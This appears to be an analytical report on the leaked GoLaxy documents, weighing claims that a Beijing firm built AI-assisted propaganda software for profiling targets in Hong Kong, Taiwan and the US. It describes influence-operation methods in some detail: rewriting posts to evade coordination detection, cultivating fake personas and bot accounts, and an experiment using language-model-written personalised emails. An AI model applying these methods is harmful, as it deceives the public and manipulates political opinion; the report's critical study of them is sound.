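# The GoLaxy documents and the claims of AI-driven Chinese propaganda

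## The company, the leak and the researchers' warning

The GoLaxy documents are 399 leaked pages, mostly in Chinese, from GoLaxy (中科天玑, Zhongke Tianji), a Beijing company that collects online data and analyzes public opinion for Chinese businesses and government bodies. Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee, made them public in August and September 2025. Much of the material concerns a product GoLaxy calls the Smart Propaganda System (智能宣传系统), or GoPro. GoLaxy's staff describe it as software for following political events abroad, picking out people to influence, drafting posts and publishing them through bot accounts, which are social media accounts run wholly or partly by software. The system's main foreign targets are Hong Kong and Taiwan.

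An influence operation is an organized attempt to change what a public believes or says while hiding who is behind it. Goldstein and Benson read the documents as evidence that a new, AI-driven kind of influence operation is already under way. GoLaxy denies this. The dispute involves four claims that are easy to confuse: that GoLaxy built the system, that a client received it, that someone used it in a real campaign, and that the campaign changed what people thought or did. A design file is decent evidence that engineers were building something, but it is no evidence that what they built influenced voters.

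### A company from a state laboratory

GoLaxy came out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the state research body directly under China's cabinet. *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund report by Ohlberg (2026), traces the company to a software laboratory at the Academy's Institute of Computing Technology that dates from 1998. Goldstein and Benson put the founding in 2010, but Ohlberg found an archived GoLaxy web page from 2009 that already advertised a "Public Opinion Monitoring System" to government and corporate clients. Perhaps the laboratory was selling under the name before it set up the company. The page used the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as its example of a crisis clients would want to catch early.

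The Wire China, a business publication, reviewed corporate records in August 2025 and found that government entities own almost a third of GoLaxy, counting stakes held through other companies. The largest shareholder is Sugon, a state-backed supercomputer maker that invested in 2021. The Institute of Computing Technology holds a 20 percent stake through an asset management company. One GoLaxy director is a vice president of Sugon and was GoLaxy's president as recently as August 2024. Another helps run the institute's asset management company.

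Accounts differ on who chairs GoLaxy. Ohlberg names Cheng Xueqi, the institute's deputy director and head of its Key Laboratory of Network Data Science and Technology. The Wire China lists Yu Zhihua, a longtime Academy researcher and deputy director of a state-backed data science laboratory. Both are state scientists, and the post may have passed from one to the other.

The leaked pages make it even harder to separate the company from the laboratory. In one GoLaxy pitch script, the speaker welcomes visiting leaders of the Academy on behalf of the institute's Key Laboratory rather than a company, and presents GoPro as the work of a research team of more than fifty people. The speaker adds that the institute has made smart propaganda one of its eight priority fields. Under a design specification for one part of the system, the laboratory provides the servers and the user data, and the company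 provides the security module. Ohlberg seems right that GoLaxy "appears to function as the commercial interface" for a group of researchers inside the institute.

Ohlberg treats GoLaxy as one example of what she calls the public sentiment industry, the firms that party and government bodies pay to monitor and steer online opinion. The Chinese Communist Party regards a surge of public anger online as a threat to its hold on power, and officials who fail to contain one can damage their careers. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to such incidents. Propaganda departments, police bureaus, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices then began routinely buying monitoring services. No single vendor dominates the market. Many vendors belong to state media groups, and others, like GoLaxy, are offshoots of research institutes.

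The industry also sells tools for intervening in online discussion. Some vendors offer apps that let an administrator assign tasks and talking points to online commentators, who are still mostly people. According to Ohlberg, the business expanded to foreign platforms for two reasons. Chinese citizens and the diaspora use them, so even officials in minor cities want them covered, and military and security units see them as a field of competition with the West. Those units seldom disclose what they buy, which is one reason a leak like this one attracts so much attention.

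The files should also be read with caution because a vendor in a crowded market has an incentive to promise more than it can deliver. *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press analysis of GoLaxy and Geedge Networks, another firm whose documents leaked. The analysis concludes that quarterly targets and competitive bids shape Chinese propaganda work as much as ideology does.

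### How the files came out

In April 2025 Goldstein, a former head of the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, was at a conference when a colleague he trusted sent him a link. He told The Record, for its article *The GoLaxy papers*, that he scanned the link for malware, opened it and found PDFs in Mandarin with technical diagrams and photographs of prominent Americans. At first he thought it was spam. He does not read Mandarin, so he spent the night feeding passages to a language model. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* describes the colleague as a security researcher, but neither article gives a name.

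Goldstein then brought in Benson, a political scientist who had lived in Taiwan and reads Mandarin. Benson was "very skeptical" at first, as he explained on a Lawfare podcast about *The GoLaxy Revelations* (Rozenshtein, Benson and colleagues, 2025). He thought the files might damage his computer or be the start of a scam, and he had seen many things come out of China that were not worth much time. Reading the files changed his mind. He singled out a strategy document that openly sets out the purpose of information warfare against targets such as Taiwan and the United States, and justifies it on the ground that the Americans do the same. Benson, a scholar of international conflict who said that influence operations were not his background, based his judgment on the files' content and not on a forensic test.

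The New York Times broke the story in early August 2025, on the 5th according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). It ran a guest essay by the two researchers and a news report by its own staff, who had reviewed the documents. Vanderbilt released the pages in stages. On 8 September the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) announced that it was putting nearly 400 pages online. On the archive's web page, *The GoLaxy Documents*, Goldstein and Benson invite policymakers, journalists and the public to examine the evidence. Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, has since examined it at length.

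### What the archive holds, and whether it is genuine

The GoLaxy files include design specifications, plans, a weekly report, complaints from staff, and scripts for presentations to the Academy's leaders and other officials. A table of sales targets for 2020 sets the security sales team a total of 42 million yuan, although three of the five salespeople listed had yet to be hired. A form for the 2021 targets is still blank, with "XXX" placeholders. A requirements document dated 6 March 2024 covers a "QB" analysis and monitoring system; the letters are probably short for *qingbao*, intelligence.

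That date is an exception. Most of the pages are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). One undated pitch script treats the Hong Kong national security law of 2020 as a recent event, which dates it to around that year, well before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The automatic drafting of posts that its speaker promises is therefore older technology than the chatbots a reader today is likely to picture. Quoting the archive as a description of GoLaxy "now" combines material from several years, during which the product was changing.

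Many pages are images with no machine-readable text. A keyword search, or a language model that works from the extracted text, will miss whatever is on them, so a passage may be there even if neither method finds it.

The documents are probably real, though the evidence is circumstantial. The Times reported that they appear to come from a disgruntled employee upset about wages and working conditions, and Benson has said that he and Goldstein reached the same conclusion. That would explain why staff complaints appear alongside sales pitches, but it remains an inference about someone nobody has publicly identified. The archive's mundane contents also slightly support its authenticity, since a forger who wanted to alarm Americans would have little reason to invent a blank target form, though a careful one might.

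GoLaxy's own conduct is more informative. After Times reporters contacted the company, it began removing references to its national security work from its website. Goldstein, who watched the changes, told The Record that a whole section on government relationships disappeared. Defense One found that the deleted items included a blog post about pitching the company's AI tools to senior police and security officials. So GoLaxy had publicly advertised some of the ties that appear in the leaked files. But it might have removed the material merely to avoid trouble, and ties to the police don't show that it ran a campaign in Taiwan.

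Unnamed former US officials told the Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's partnerships with Chinese intelligence, including the Ministry of State Security, and with internal security agencies. This is the only corroboration from people with access to secret sources. It covers only the partnerships, and no evidence that readers can check supports it. The same officials said the US had seen no evidence of GoLaxy influence operations inside the United States.

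Together, this evidence makes wholesale forgery unlikely, but it gives much less reason to believe that what GoLaxy wrote is true. Benson himself wondered whether the documents were "overclaiming their connection" to the state as he read them, and a genuine sales pitch can be full of exaggeration.

### The warning and the denial

Goldstein and Benson's main conclusion, in the essay The Salt Lake Tribune ran as *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act*, is that AI-driven propaganda is "no longer a hypothetical future threat." They call it operational because GoLaxy, they write, has already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and may be preparing to expand to the United States. They call it personalized because the company builds psychological profiles and fits its content to each person's values and vulnerabilities. They also consider it hard to detect because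 personas (invented people, each behind one or more fake accounts) can hold what looks like an ordinary conversation and adapt as it goes.

In Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action*, Benson said experts used to think that cost, scale and human labor limited propaganda, but the GoLaxy discovery "showed those limits no longer apply." Goldstein added that nobody had been able to tailor messages to individuals before.

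The essay's details are more cautious than its headline. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge that the documents contain no specific examples of the conversations they warn about. Their account of Taiwan's 2024 election says that GoLaxy "most likely" supplied information and "recommended" using bot networks, not that it ran them. Generative AI, the kind that writes fluent text on request, is central to the warning, but part of the case is inference. Goldstein explained on the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues that the system diagrams show older kinds of neural network. He and Benson extrapolated the move to generative AI from partnerships they found on GoLaxy's website, with Sugon and with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models. The extrapolation is reasonable, since any firm in this business would want such models. But it only indicates where GoLaxy was probably heading, which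 is not enough to support the word "operational."

GoLaxy rejected nearly all of this. It told the Times that it works in business intelligence, and denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, or providing technical support for activities in Hong Kong or Taiwan. It said its products rely mainly on open-source data and that it does not specially collect data on US officials. It called the newspaper's information "misinformation," but in the quoted parts of its replies it does not claim that the documents were forged. The company also described itself as a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no affiliation to any government organization, which is hard to reconcile with the institute's 20 percent stake in the corporate records. The weakness of that claim does not disprove the others, and the denial about Hong Kong and Taiwan has to be judged on separate evidence.

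In the essay, the researchers ask universities to map how AI, open-source intelligence and online influence campaigns are converging. They want the Defense Department to act against foreign influence networks, the FBI to work with platforms on identifying false personas, and industry to get better at detecting synthetic content, since "if we can't identify it, we can't stop it." Goldstein told reporters that August that he would rather put effort into academic research and private detection tools than new regulation. He may be right, but he has an interest in the proposal because he runs a university lab that works on telling AI personas from humans.

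By May 2026, Benson and Goldstein were also calling for stricter US export controls on advanced chips, in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026). Their evidence comes mainly from Geedge Networks, the other firm whose documents leaked, which makes censorship and monitoring equipment. Its researchers discussed "GPU limitations" in 2024 and afterwards turned to less demanding methods. Benson and Goldstein concede that China will find workarounds but argue that delay is still valuable. That argument is serious for surveillance of whole populations, which needs enormous computing power, but it is weaker for GoLaxy's fake accounts. When discussing on the podcast what such a system could look like, Goldstein had said he thought of the parts as things he could potentially build on his laptop.

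### How governments have responded

In September 2025 a Taiwanese national security official, speaking anonymously, cited the Vanderbilt research and went further than it did. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the official said that GoLaxy was affiliated with the Chinese military and that its work had already been used in disinformation and deepfakes during the 2024 elections. The newspaper gives no separate evidence that the work was used this way, so its report does not independently confirm the leak.

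Taiwan's National Security Bureau made a more formal statement on 11 January 2026, when it published its analysis of Chinese "cognitive warfare" in 2025. Fang (2026) reports in *China Employs 'Government-Civilian Partnership' in Cognitive Warfare Targeting Taiwan, Report Says* that the bureau named GoLaxy and another firm, Meiya Pico, as companies that Chinese party, intelligence and military bodies had directed to collect data on Taiwanese politicians and opinion leaders for targeted propaganda. Fang writes for an outlet of Epoch Media Group, which is strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. The Taipei Times (2026) reported the same finding about "Chinese information technology (IT) companies" without naming any. Neither article explains how the bureau knows this or whether it drew on the Vanderbilt archive. The bureau's remedies were general. It announced more cooperation with fact-checking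 groups and platforms, and urged the platforms to take down false information.

When the documents leaked, the Trump administration had already dismantled the teams at the State Department, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that used to warn the public about foreign influence campaigns, as The New York Times noted in its first report. Those teams were among those who might have acted on the essay's recommendations. The United States restricts exports to Sugon and has had Meiya Pico on a blacklist since 2019. The Wire China marks the Institute of Computing Technology as blacklisted too. But neither Ohlberg's report of April 2026 nor Benson and Goldstein's May 2026 paper on export controls mentions a sanction or an export listing of GoLaxy.

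## How the documents describe finding and profiling targets

Before GoPro can send anyone a message, its operators must find out what people are arguing about and who is leading the argument. GoLaxy's staff present these tasks as the first two of the system's four functions. The fullest accounts are in two Chinese pitch scripts from around 2020, one in the name of the company's team and the other in that of the Academy laboratory behind it. On the archive's web page, Goldstein and Benson write that GoLaxy "builds precision profiles." The scripts do promise precision, but the engineers' own papers describe a cruder product.

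### From posts to political events

According to the company's script in the GoLaxy files, GoPro draws on 8 million sources, including traditional media, social networks and messaging services. A collection platform called WDE gathers political, military, diplomatic and economic material about places such as Hong Kong, Taiwan, the United States and India. Each day the software groups this material into what the speaker calls, in translation, "hot and sensitive political events" in each region. It then looks for topics, media outlets and people connected to each event and tries to determine their positions.

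The laboratory's speaker adds that the software estimates how much attention an event is getting and where the trend is heading, and that it labels social media accounts on several platforms by sentiment, political stance and opinion. Neither speaker explains how the software chooses a label or how often the label is wrong. Software of that period often misread sarcasm, and an operator who trusted a wrong label could attack a supporter by mistake.

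According to The New York Times, the documents describe GoLaxy collecting 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook, as well as posts and user data from Weibo. If the X and Facebook figures cover the same period, GoLaxy was collecting 400 posts from X for every one from Facebook, so its picture of foreign opinion would depend heavily on X users.

The March 2024 specification for the "QB" system extends collection to video. Software would read on-screen text and transcribe speech so an analyst could search clips by keyword. The system would also cover shop listings, including prices and accepted currencies, on the "S net" and "A net," which probably stand for the deep web (深网) and the dark web (暗网).

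In an internal planning presentation in GoLaxy's files, the presenters are less confident about this data. They list a lack of "special data" among the obstacles to writing good intelligence reports, along with analysis that is too shallow and offers too little inside information. They propose attaching the team to government units, whose names they mask with asterisks, and sorting open-source intelligence for them.

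### What goes into a profile

A design document for GoPro's group-analysis module describes how an operator would use an event to find a list of people. The operator enters keywords, a time span, a platform and a region, and can add accounts that already seem important. The laboratory's data platform runs the search, which the engineers expect to be slow, and returns a group of matching accounts. The operator can then open a page on the group's activity, keywords and topics, or a page on an individual account.

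The engineers define a profile (用户画像, literally "user portrait") as a data record of an account holder's attributes, behavior and expectations. Their main table has fields for real name, sex, birthday, email address, location and whether the platform has verified the account. A second table lists the numbers of followers, posts, reposts and comments, with the previous day's figures. Only media accounts and "key accounts" get a breakdown by topic.

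Neither table has a field for political stance, let alone for someone's values or fears. This weakens the claim in Goldstein and Benson's Salt Lake Tribune essay that GoLaxy's systems already build "dynamic psychological profiles". The laboratory may have kept such judgments on its own platform, which was to supply the module with finished analysis, and the archive's image-only pages may contain more. But in the searchable text, psychological analysis is mostly an ambition. The laboratory's speaker claims only an initial ability to profile the psychology of groups, and a long research proposal in the GoLaxy files lists "psychological vulnerability analysis" (心理脆弱性分析) among the subjects still to be studied. The files are better evidence that GoLaxy and the laboratory wanted psychological profiles of individuals than that they had them.

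### Hong Kong in 2020

Both speakers use the argument over Hong Kong's national security law as an example of selecting targets. In the laboratory's version, the team was monitoring 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and used a "broad-spectrum association technique" (广谱关联技术), which neither speaker explains, to pick out more than 3,000 main participants and more than 100 online opinion leaders. The team then profiled these people's habits, political leanings and views to provide, in the speaker's words, "precise target objects" for guiding opinion.

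The company's speaker starts from a much larger pool of "9.66 million Twitter users and 180,000 Hong Kong users." The Chinese wording leaves it unclear whether the second number is part of the first. The 3,000 participants are about one in 3,200 of the 9.66 million, and the opinion leaders are roughly one in 97,000.

The two versions are hard to reconcile. The company's speaker attributes the same 3,000 participants and 100 opinion leaders to two events, the security law and a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state. A second event and a pool more than fifty times as large should have produced more names. Perhaps one speechwriter copied the other's numbers without checking what they covered. The figures come from a sales pitch, and nobody outside the project has seen the list behind them.

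It is unclear exactly who the "Hong Kong users" were. An undated progress report on user profiling, near the end of the GoLaxy files, describes how the team assembled such a pool. The team wanted to profile 200,000 of an estimated 750,000 Hong Kong users on Twitter. It collected accounts from many places, inferred where their owners lived, and gathered every account that was "possibly" (可能) from Hong Kong. This produced more than 170,000 accounts. The scripts' figure of 180,000 is close enough that both are probably counts of the same pool at different times.

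The selection began with a guess about who lived in Hong Kong. The team doesn't describe how it inferred this or report testing the method against people known to live there. An emigrant in Canada who posted in Cantonese about the law might have ended up in the pool, while a resident who gave no clue to their location might have been left out. Even if every guess was right, the pool covered less than a quarter of the city's estimated Twitter users.

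According to the same report, the team held data on 32,148,771 Twitter accounts, with 245,799,086 pieces of content from them, and on 45,302,104 Weibo accounts, with 434,230,549 pieces of content. That is an average of fewer than eight items per Twitter account and fewer than ten per Weibo account. The team also had about 9.5 million records of relationships between Twitter users, or fewer than one for every three accounts. The Hong Kong accounts may have been covered much better than average. But eight posts are little evidence of what someone believes, and a network map with so few links would miss many of the influential people in a debate.

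The team had built a search tool, PYou, that could find users by nickname, location, keyword or hashtag. The team planned to add each person's sex, age, occupation and education level. It was still exploring how to display a profile, and called this work preliminary.

### The Taiwan database

The data on Taiwan sounds far more thorough. According to The Online Citizen's account of Doublethink Lab's analysis, GoLaxy had files on 170 politicians, including President William Lai, his predecessor Tsai Ing-wen and the former Taipei mayor Ko Wen-je. The files give each person's party, career, birthplace, residence, education and religion, with a short biography. The database also covers 75 political parties, 1,478 companies, more than 13,000 religious organizations and nearly 24,000 civic associations.

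Its largest component is about 23 million household registration records from closed databases. Taiwan has roughly 23 million people, so that would be a record for nearly everyone. The press accounts of Doublethink Lab's work don't explain how GoLaxy obtained the records or whether anyone has checked that they are real. If they are real, they are hard to reconcile with the company's statement that its products rely "mainly" on open-source data, although "mainly" allows some exceptions.

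A registration record identifies a person but doesn't show what they think, so it is probably used to match names in the news or owners of online accounts with real people. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that the database supports "virtual-real mapping," which appears to mean this kind of matching, with more than 6.2 million articles and posts, at least 10,000 sources worldwide and about 5,000 key social media accounts that GoLaxy had marked as targets. Goldstein and Benson similarly counted profiles of over 5,000 Taiwanese accounts.

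GoLaxy organized part of this material as a knowledge graph, a database of linked people and organizations. A political party's entry gives its founders, leaders, estimated membership and contact details, and has a field for its "attitude toward China." Because the graph also links party leaders to their offices and to map coordinates, a user can ask questions that combine these details, such as which politicians in the "pan-green" camp (the parties around the Democratic Progressive Party) lead anti-China campaigns in a given area, or which figures in the "pan-blue" camp (which favors closer ties with Beijing) hold key positions in the political system. Many of the answers are in public records, but the graph would let a user get them in seconds for any district.

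GoLaxy also wanted to sort people by how they might respond to Beijing. One project was to collect at least 50,000 news articles about Taiwan and put the people mentioned in them into four groups: hardliner, friendly, swing and objective. Each group was to contain at least 1,000 key people. The Taipei Times writes that each category "contained" that many, while The Online Citizen describes the number as an aim. An aim is more likely, because round minimums are typical of a project plan and 4,000 classified people would be far more than 170 politician files.

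The sorting was probably meant to help choose whom to target first. In the research proposal, the drafters say they want to intervene in the thinking of "hostile targets, metastable groups and the general public" (敌对目标、亚稳定人群和普通大众). "Metastable" is a physics term for something that holds steady until a push tips it over. The swing group seems to be the Taiwanese version of this category, and a propagandist with a limited budget would probably start there.

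### The American material

The archive's most detailed document about American politics is the election template in the March 2024 specification, which GoLaxy's product team wrote eight months before the presidential vote. The template is a dashboard that follows the contest from the primaries to the inauguration. Primary results and the election calendar would come from ABC News, forecasts from polling and betting sites, campaign-finance data from the Federal Election Commission, and biographies from Wikidata, a free public database.

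The dashboard mixes ordinary election coverage with features that have an obvious Chinese angle. It would print in red any campaign pledge that touched on China or its national security, and let users filter a candidate's activities for those concerning China, Russia or North Korea. It would rank the online commentators discussing the election, profile their followers by sex, age, education, occupation and active hours, and show the proportion who were single. After the vote, it would list foreign leaders in the order in which they congratulated the winner.

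Much of this did not yet exist. The team notes that the company has no database of events and no accumulated data on past elections, and suggests entering some of it by hand. It has not yet chosen the polling sites. For three functions (managing the knowledge graph, analyzing links between people, and mapping events in time and space), the team writes only that the requirements are undecided and that the user wants as few steps as possible. The planned system covers search, monitoring, analysis and reports, but has no function for posting.

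Reports of profiles on individual Americans are harder to pin down because the sources disagree about what GoLaxy held.

| Account | Members of Congress | Other Americans |
|---|---|---|
| The Salt Lake Tribune (Goldstein and Benson's essay) | At least 117 | Over 2,000 political figures and thought leaders |
| The New York Times | 117 current and former members; those listed are all Republicans | More than 2,000 political and public figures; 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters |
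| The Record | At least 117 Republicans | 2,000 public figures; thousands of right-wing influencers |
| Defense One | At least 117 sitting lawmakers | More than 2,000 political and thought leaders; thousands of right-wing influencers |
| The Online Citizen | The whole 117th Congress | Over 4,000 political figures; about 6,000 journalists and academics |
| Taipei Times (commentary) | All sitting members | More than 4,000 political and public figures |

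The 117th Congress, which sat from January 2021 to January 2023, had 535 voting seats, far more than 117. The matching number is suspicious, and confusing the Chinese for "117 members" (117名) with "the 117th" (第117届) would explain the conflict. But none of these accounts quotes the Chinese, and the archive's searchable text doesn't settle the matter. The three Republicans whom The New York Times names, Byron Donalds, Chip Roy and Andy Biggs, all served in the 117th Congress and would fit either reading.

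If GoLaxy had all 535 members of Congress on its list, someone may simply have copied a public roster, but a selection of 117 Republicans would suggest a particular interest in one party. The Times thought it likely that the firm had also collected information on Democrats, and Goldstein told Rozenshtein and colleagues that he and Benson took their "couple screenshots" to be a representative sample of a larger group. He also said it was unclear what GoLaxy was collecting about these people, as he had seen mainly headshots.

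### From a profile to a message

A Taipei Times commentary from June 2026 says that GoLaxy uses the household records and the congressional data "to produce targeted propaganda," which goes further than the evidence. The Hong Kong case is the only example here in which a speaker moves directly from selecting people to acting on the selection. He promises a quick rebuttal of their "fallacies," but he names no account and quotes no message.

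Chinese clients have other reasons to collect this kind of information. The Jamestown Foundation's *Evaluating the Utility of Global Data Collection by Chinese Firms*, which examines the company TRS, describes how the Communist Party hopes to use opinion monitoring at home and abroad for early warning of destabilizing events. One request form in the GoLaxy files fits that description well. It lists more than a dozen countries to cover, from Pakistan and Myanmar to Nigeria and Angola, along with their political leaders, generals, powerful families, tribal chiefs and terrorist commanders. The events of interest include coups, border clashes, tax changes and anything involving Chinese-funded companies. A business with staff in those countries would want all of this information to keep them safe.

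A client who bought a file for early warning could later use it to pick targets. But a file on Tsai Ing-wen or Byron Donalds is evidence only that GoLaxy collected information about them and had some interest in them. To show that anyone used the file to send propaganda to or about either politician, researchers would need to find the messages or the accounts that posted them.

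## How the documents describe writing posts and running fake accounts

GoPro's other two functions are writing posts and publishing them through fake accounts. Goldstein and Benson's warning depends mostly on these, because software that did both well could replace the many paid commenters that earlier propaganda campaigns needed. Judging by the files, GoLaxy and the laboratory found publishing harder than writing, because the software could always produce another draft, while fake accounts took time to build up and platforms could delete them at any moment.

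### The writing tools of 2020

In the laboratory's pitch script in the GoLaxy files, the speaker uses a video to demonstrate four writing tools. One continues the operator's text, and another suggests source material from many outlets. A third "washes" (洗) a finished draft into several new ones that keep the meaning but change the wording, and the fourth produces long articles. The speaker presents all four as help for human writers. A plan for 2021 still describes GoPro's core value as "intelligently assisting" (智能辅助) targeted propaganda abroad.

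Rewriting was probably the most useful of these tools to a propagandist, because a platform can easily detect coordination when many accounts post identical text. The Record notes that Chinese state-backed accounts were easy to spot during the 2019 Hong Kong protests partly because they repeated the same lines. An operator with twenty versions of one draft could avoid that repetition.

The tools predate ChatGPT, but they were plausible for their time. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large language model, appeared in 2020. Renée DiResta, a Georgetown University researcher who studies influence operations, recalled on the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues that she and others with early access soon began writing about how such models would change propaganda. Rozenshtein remembered that GPT-3 could imitate a writer's style fairly well, but its text would become confused and drift off topic. Neither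 GoPro script includes a sample of the software's output, so there is no way to tell whether the laboratory's tool for long articles was any better.

### Using an opponent's own arguments

The company's speaker spends more time on what to write. He wants the team to look for falsehoods and gaps in logic in what opponents say about China, and for disagreements on the opponents' side. He suggests, for example, quoting Elon Musk's remarks about China's handling of Covid-19 against American and other Western criticism. He calls this turning the opponent's spear on the opponent's shield. He mentions the writing tools only afterwards, as a way to produce good stories about China's fight against the pandemic.

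A propagandist who quotes Musk doesn't have to invent anything, and a Western reader may trust an American businessman more than a Chinese official. The tactic also exposes a weakness in Goldstein and Benson's proposal for better detection of synthetic content, since a detector would not flag a real quotation. Investigators would have to notice that the accounts spreading it were fake.

In a set of planning slides, the team applies the same idea to elections for Hong Kong's legislature. It would keep a batch of accounts on Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Telegram and use them to reply to anti-China accounts in Cantonese and English. The replies were meant to sound reasonable and to split the other side's supporters. The slides have "human plus algorithm" (人工加算法) in brackets after this step. The team hoped to build a system in two or three months, using existing technology wherever possible,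 which suggests the system would be fairly modest.

### Does DeepSeek write the posts?

Many reports connect GoLaxy with DeepSeek, but the well-supported evidence is limited to two claims by the company, neither of which concerns fake accounts. According to The New York Times, GoLaxy said on its website that its public-facing platform had begun using DeepSeek. Ohlberg found GoLaxy among the companies claiming that DeepSeek's products had improved their opinion monitoring.

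Goldstein made a stronger claim in August 2025. "Some of the documents refer to the company using DeepSeek in this," he told Thomson of The Register, a technology news site. By October he was giving Rozenshtein and colleagues the more cautious account, in which the evidence for the partnership came from the website and the move to generative AI was an extrapolation. DeepSeek does not appear in the archive's searchable text, though it could be named on one of the image-only pages. Goldstein may have been confusing the documents with the website, since he immediately went on to tell Thomson that GoLaxy had deleted references to the technology from its site.

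Other outlets then made the claim stronger. SC Media's *Chinese firm linked to AI propaganda campaign*, a summary of The Register's article, reports Goldstein as saying that GoLaxy uses systems like DeepSeek to create fake profiles, which is more than he says in the quotation. The Record writes that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek to "animate" its psychological profiles. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that GoLaxy has created its personas with tools including DeepSeek's open-source reasoning model, but adds that Axios could not verify the documents.

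Axios reports that GoLaxy allegedly used the personas against opponents of Hong Kong's 2020 security law and before Taiwan's January 2024 election. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and released R1, its open-source reasoning model, in January 2025. If GoLaxy ran personas in those two campaigns, it must have written their posts without R1.

GoLaxy may well have added a language model to GoPro since then. Jimmy Goodrich, a China researcher who advises the RAND Corporation, told The New York Times that the company publicly says it is developing generative AI "for national strategic missions." Ohlberg concludes from the leaked files that GoLaxy is experimenting with AI systems that write and spread comments on their own. She adds that such systems still seem to be largely in testing, and that most products in the industry depend on human operators. But none of these reports cites a post, a prompt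 or a design file that ties DeepSeek to a GoLaxy persona.

Jao (2026), in *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI*, describes a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that publishes articles in bulk, in which someone had left a line from an AI prompt. The line was an instruction to rewrite an article in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers, in no more than 500 words. Somebody deleted the line within two minutes, but researchers found it in the post's editing history. GoLaxy's rewriting tool did much the same job in 2020, though Jao does not connect the post to GoLaxy.

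### How the system defines a persona

One slide presentation in the GoLaxy files advertises a system for account cultivation (养号), which means running a fake account over time so that it looks like an ordinary user's. The system covers twelve platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn, Reddit and the messaging app LINE. It has one section for managing "virtual people" and another for their social media accounts, so a single persona can presumably have accounts on several platforms.

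The operator gives each virtual persona a nationality, a language, a time zone, interests, a social role and a political leaning. The software then assigns matching actions to that persona's accounts. A fictional retired teacher in Taichung, for instance, should be online during the day in Taiwan and show interests that fit the role. A separate set of rules, hidden from the operator, blocks behavior that would be risky on a given platform.

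The routine also depends on what an account is for. The designers distinguish accounts meant to last, accounts meant to gain influence, advertising accounts and "water army" accounts (水军号), after the Chinese slang for paid posters who flood a discussion. The advertising category suggests the designers also had commercial customers in mind. No company name appears in the presentation's searchable text, and the system may not be GoLaxy's own. Ohlberg reports that GoLaxy lists Zhongke Ruijian, another company from the Academy of Sciences, as its partner for creating virtual personas.

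The most ambitious persona project concerned Taiwan. According to The Online Citizen, the team planned to simulate the preferences, thinking and speech of target audiences and to generate at least 100 virtual personas. The personas would interact in Mandarin, English and Taiwanese Hokkien, which many people in Taiwan speak at home. Using Hokkien would have made them sound more local than mainland Mandarin would. The plan had ten scripted scenarios, with text, photographs, audio and video. The Online Citizen does not report that the team met the target of 100 personas.

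### Personas for groups and personas for one person

The Record, summarizing Goldstein and Benson's findings, describes "personas handcrafted for a single target." Benson told the outlet that the personas' adaptability "really blew me away."

The persona designs in the files fit this description poorly. The attributes in the cultivation system describe the invented person, and the slides' searchable text does not mention adjusting them for a particular reader. The Taiwan project did start from audiences, but 100 personas for about 23 million people would average one for every 230,000.

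Goldstein told The Record that a decade ago he grouped people by 10 or 20 variables, such as region, race, sex, politics and income, and that this was "good enough." GoLaxy's personas, with six listed attributes, look closer to that older method than to the one he fears. Even with few personas, a language model could still tailor messages to each person. However, the scripted scenarios suggest that the team expected to plan most conversations in advance.

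Goldstein often words his claims more carefully than those who summarize them. He said generative AI makes it possible to create personas that are "in theory, tailored to the individual." On the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues, he imagined a persona designed to persuade DiResta alone, then said "That's what's coming" about such personas operating at enormous scale.

He has some evidence that individual tailoring can work. In an experiment more than a year before the podcast, he and his colleagues took people's details from LinkedIn and had a language model write each of them a personal email about presenting a paper at a faraway location. An AI-generated voice then followed up by phone. He said that between 70 and 80 percent of the recipients clicked through, but he gave no sample size and no figure for an ordinary email. Clicking on a flattering invitation is also very different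 from changing one's mind about Taiwan. The experiment makes his forecast more credible, but it is little evidence of what GoLaxy had built.

### How much a few hundred accounts could post

The laboratory's speaker claims that his team has cultivated "several hundred" (数百个) humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. He says that operators can control them from one place and that the software can automatically post, comment and repost in batches. The company's script mentions posting across platforms but gives no number of accounts. GoLaxy has denied building a bot network, and outside researchers have traced only four accounts to it. The denial could conceivably be narrowly true if the accounts belonged to the laboratory, but the two were so closely connected that this would be a technicality.

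According to a technical note from 23 November 2020, the engineers had allotted five minutes of an account's time to each post, comment or repost, and decided to increase this to ten. One account could then carry out at most 144 of these tasks a day. By a rough calculation, a hypothetical network of 300 accounts could make up to 43,200 posts, comments or reposts a day, or twice as many with the original five minutes.

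This figure is a theoretical maximum, and the archive's searchable text includes no log of what the accounts actually posted. All 300 would have to post every ten minutes, day and night, without a ban or a technical fault, and a user who does that without sleeping does not look human. If each account posted ten times a day, a busy but believable rate, the total would be 3,000 posts a day.

Even 43,200 would not be an unusual number. DiResta said on the podcast with Rozenshtein and colleagues that she too could run a bot that sent 200,000 messages in an hour, but that this would not mean anyone was engaging with them. It is also unclear how far GoLaxy connected its writing tools to its posting software. The New York Times could not tell from the documents whether the company had used GoPro to generate and distribute targeted propaganda automatically.

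A research proposal in the GoLaxy files outlines a way to get posts in front of the right people. The plan was to study how recommendation systems decide what to show each user, then use fake users to make those systems promote chosen content. According to the proposal, existing methods of this kind are easy to detect and their effects do not last. The project would also have needed a network of convincing bot accounts, which were already hard to produce.

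### Why accounts were harder to get than text

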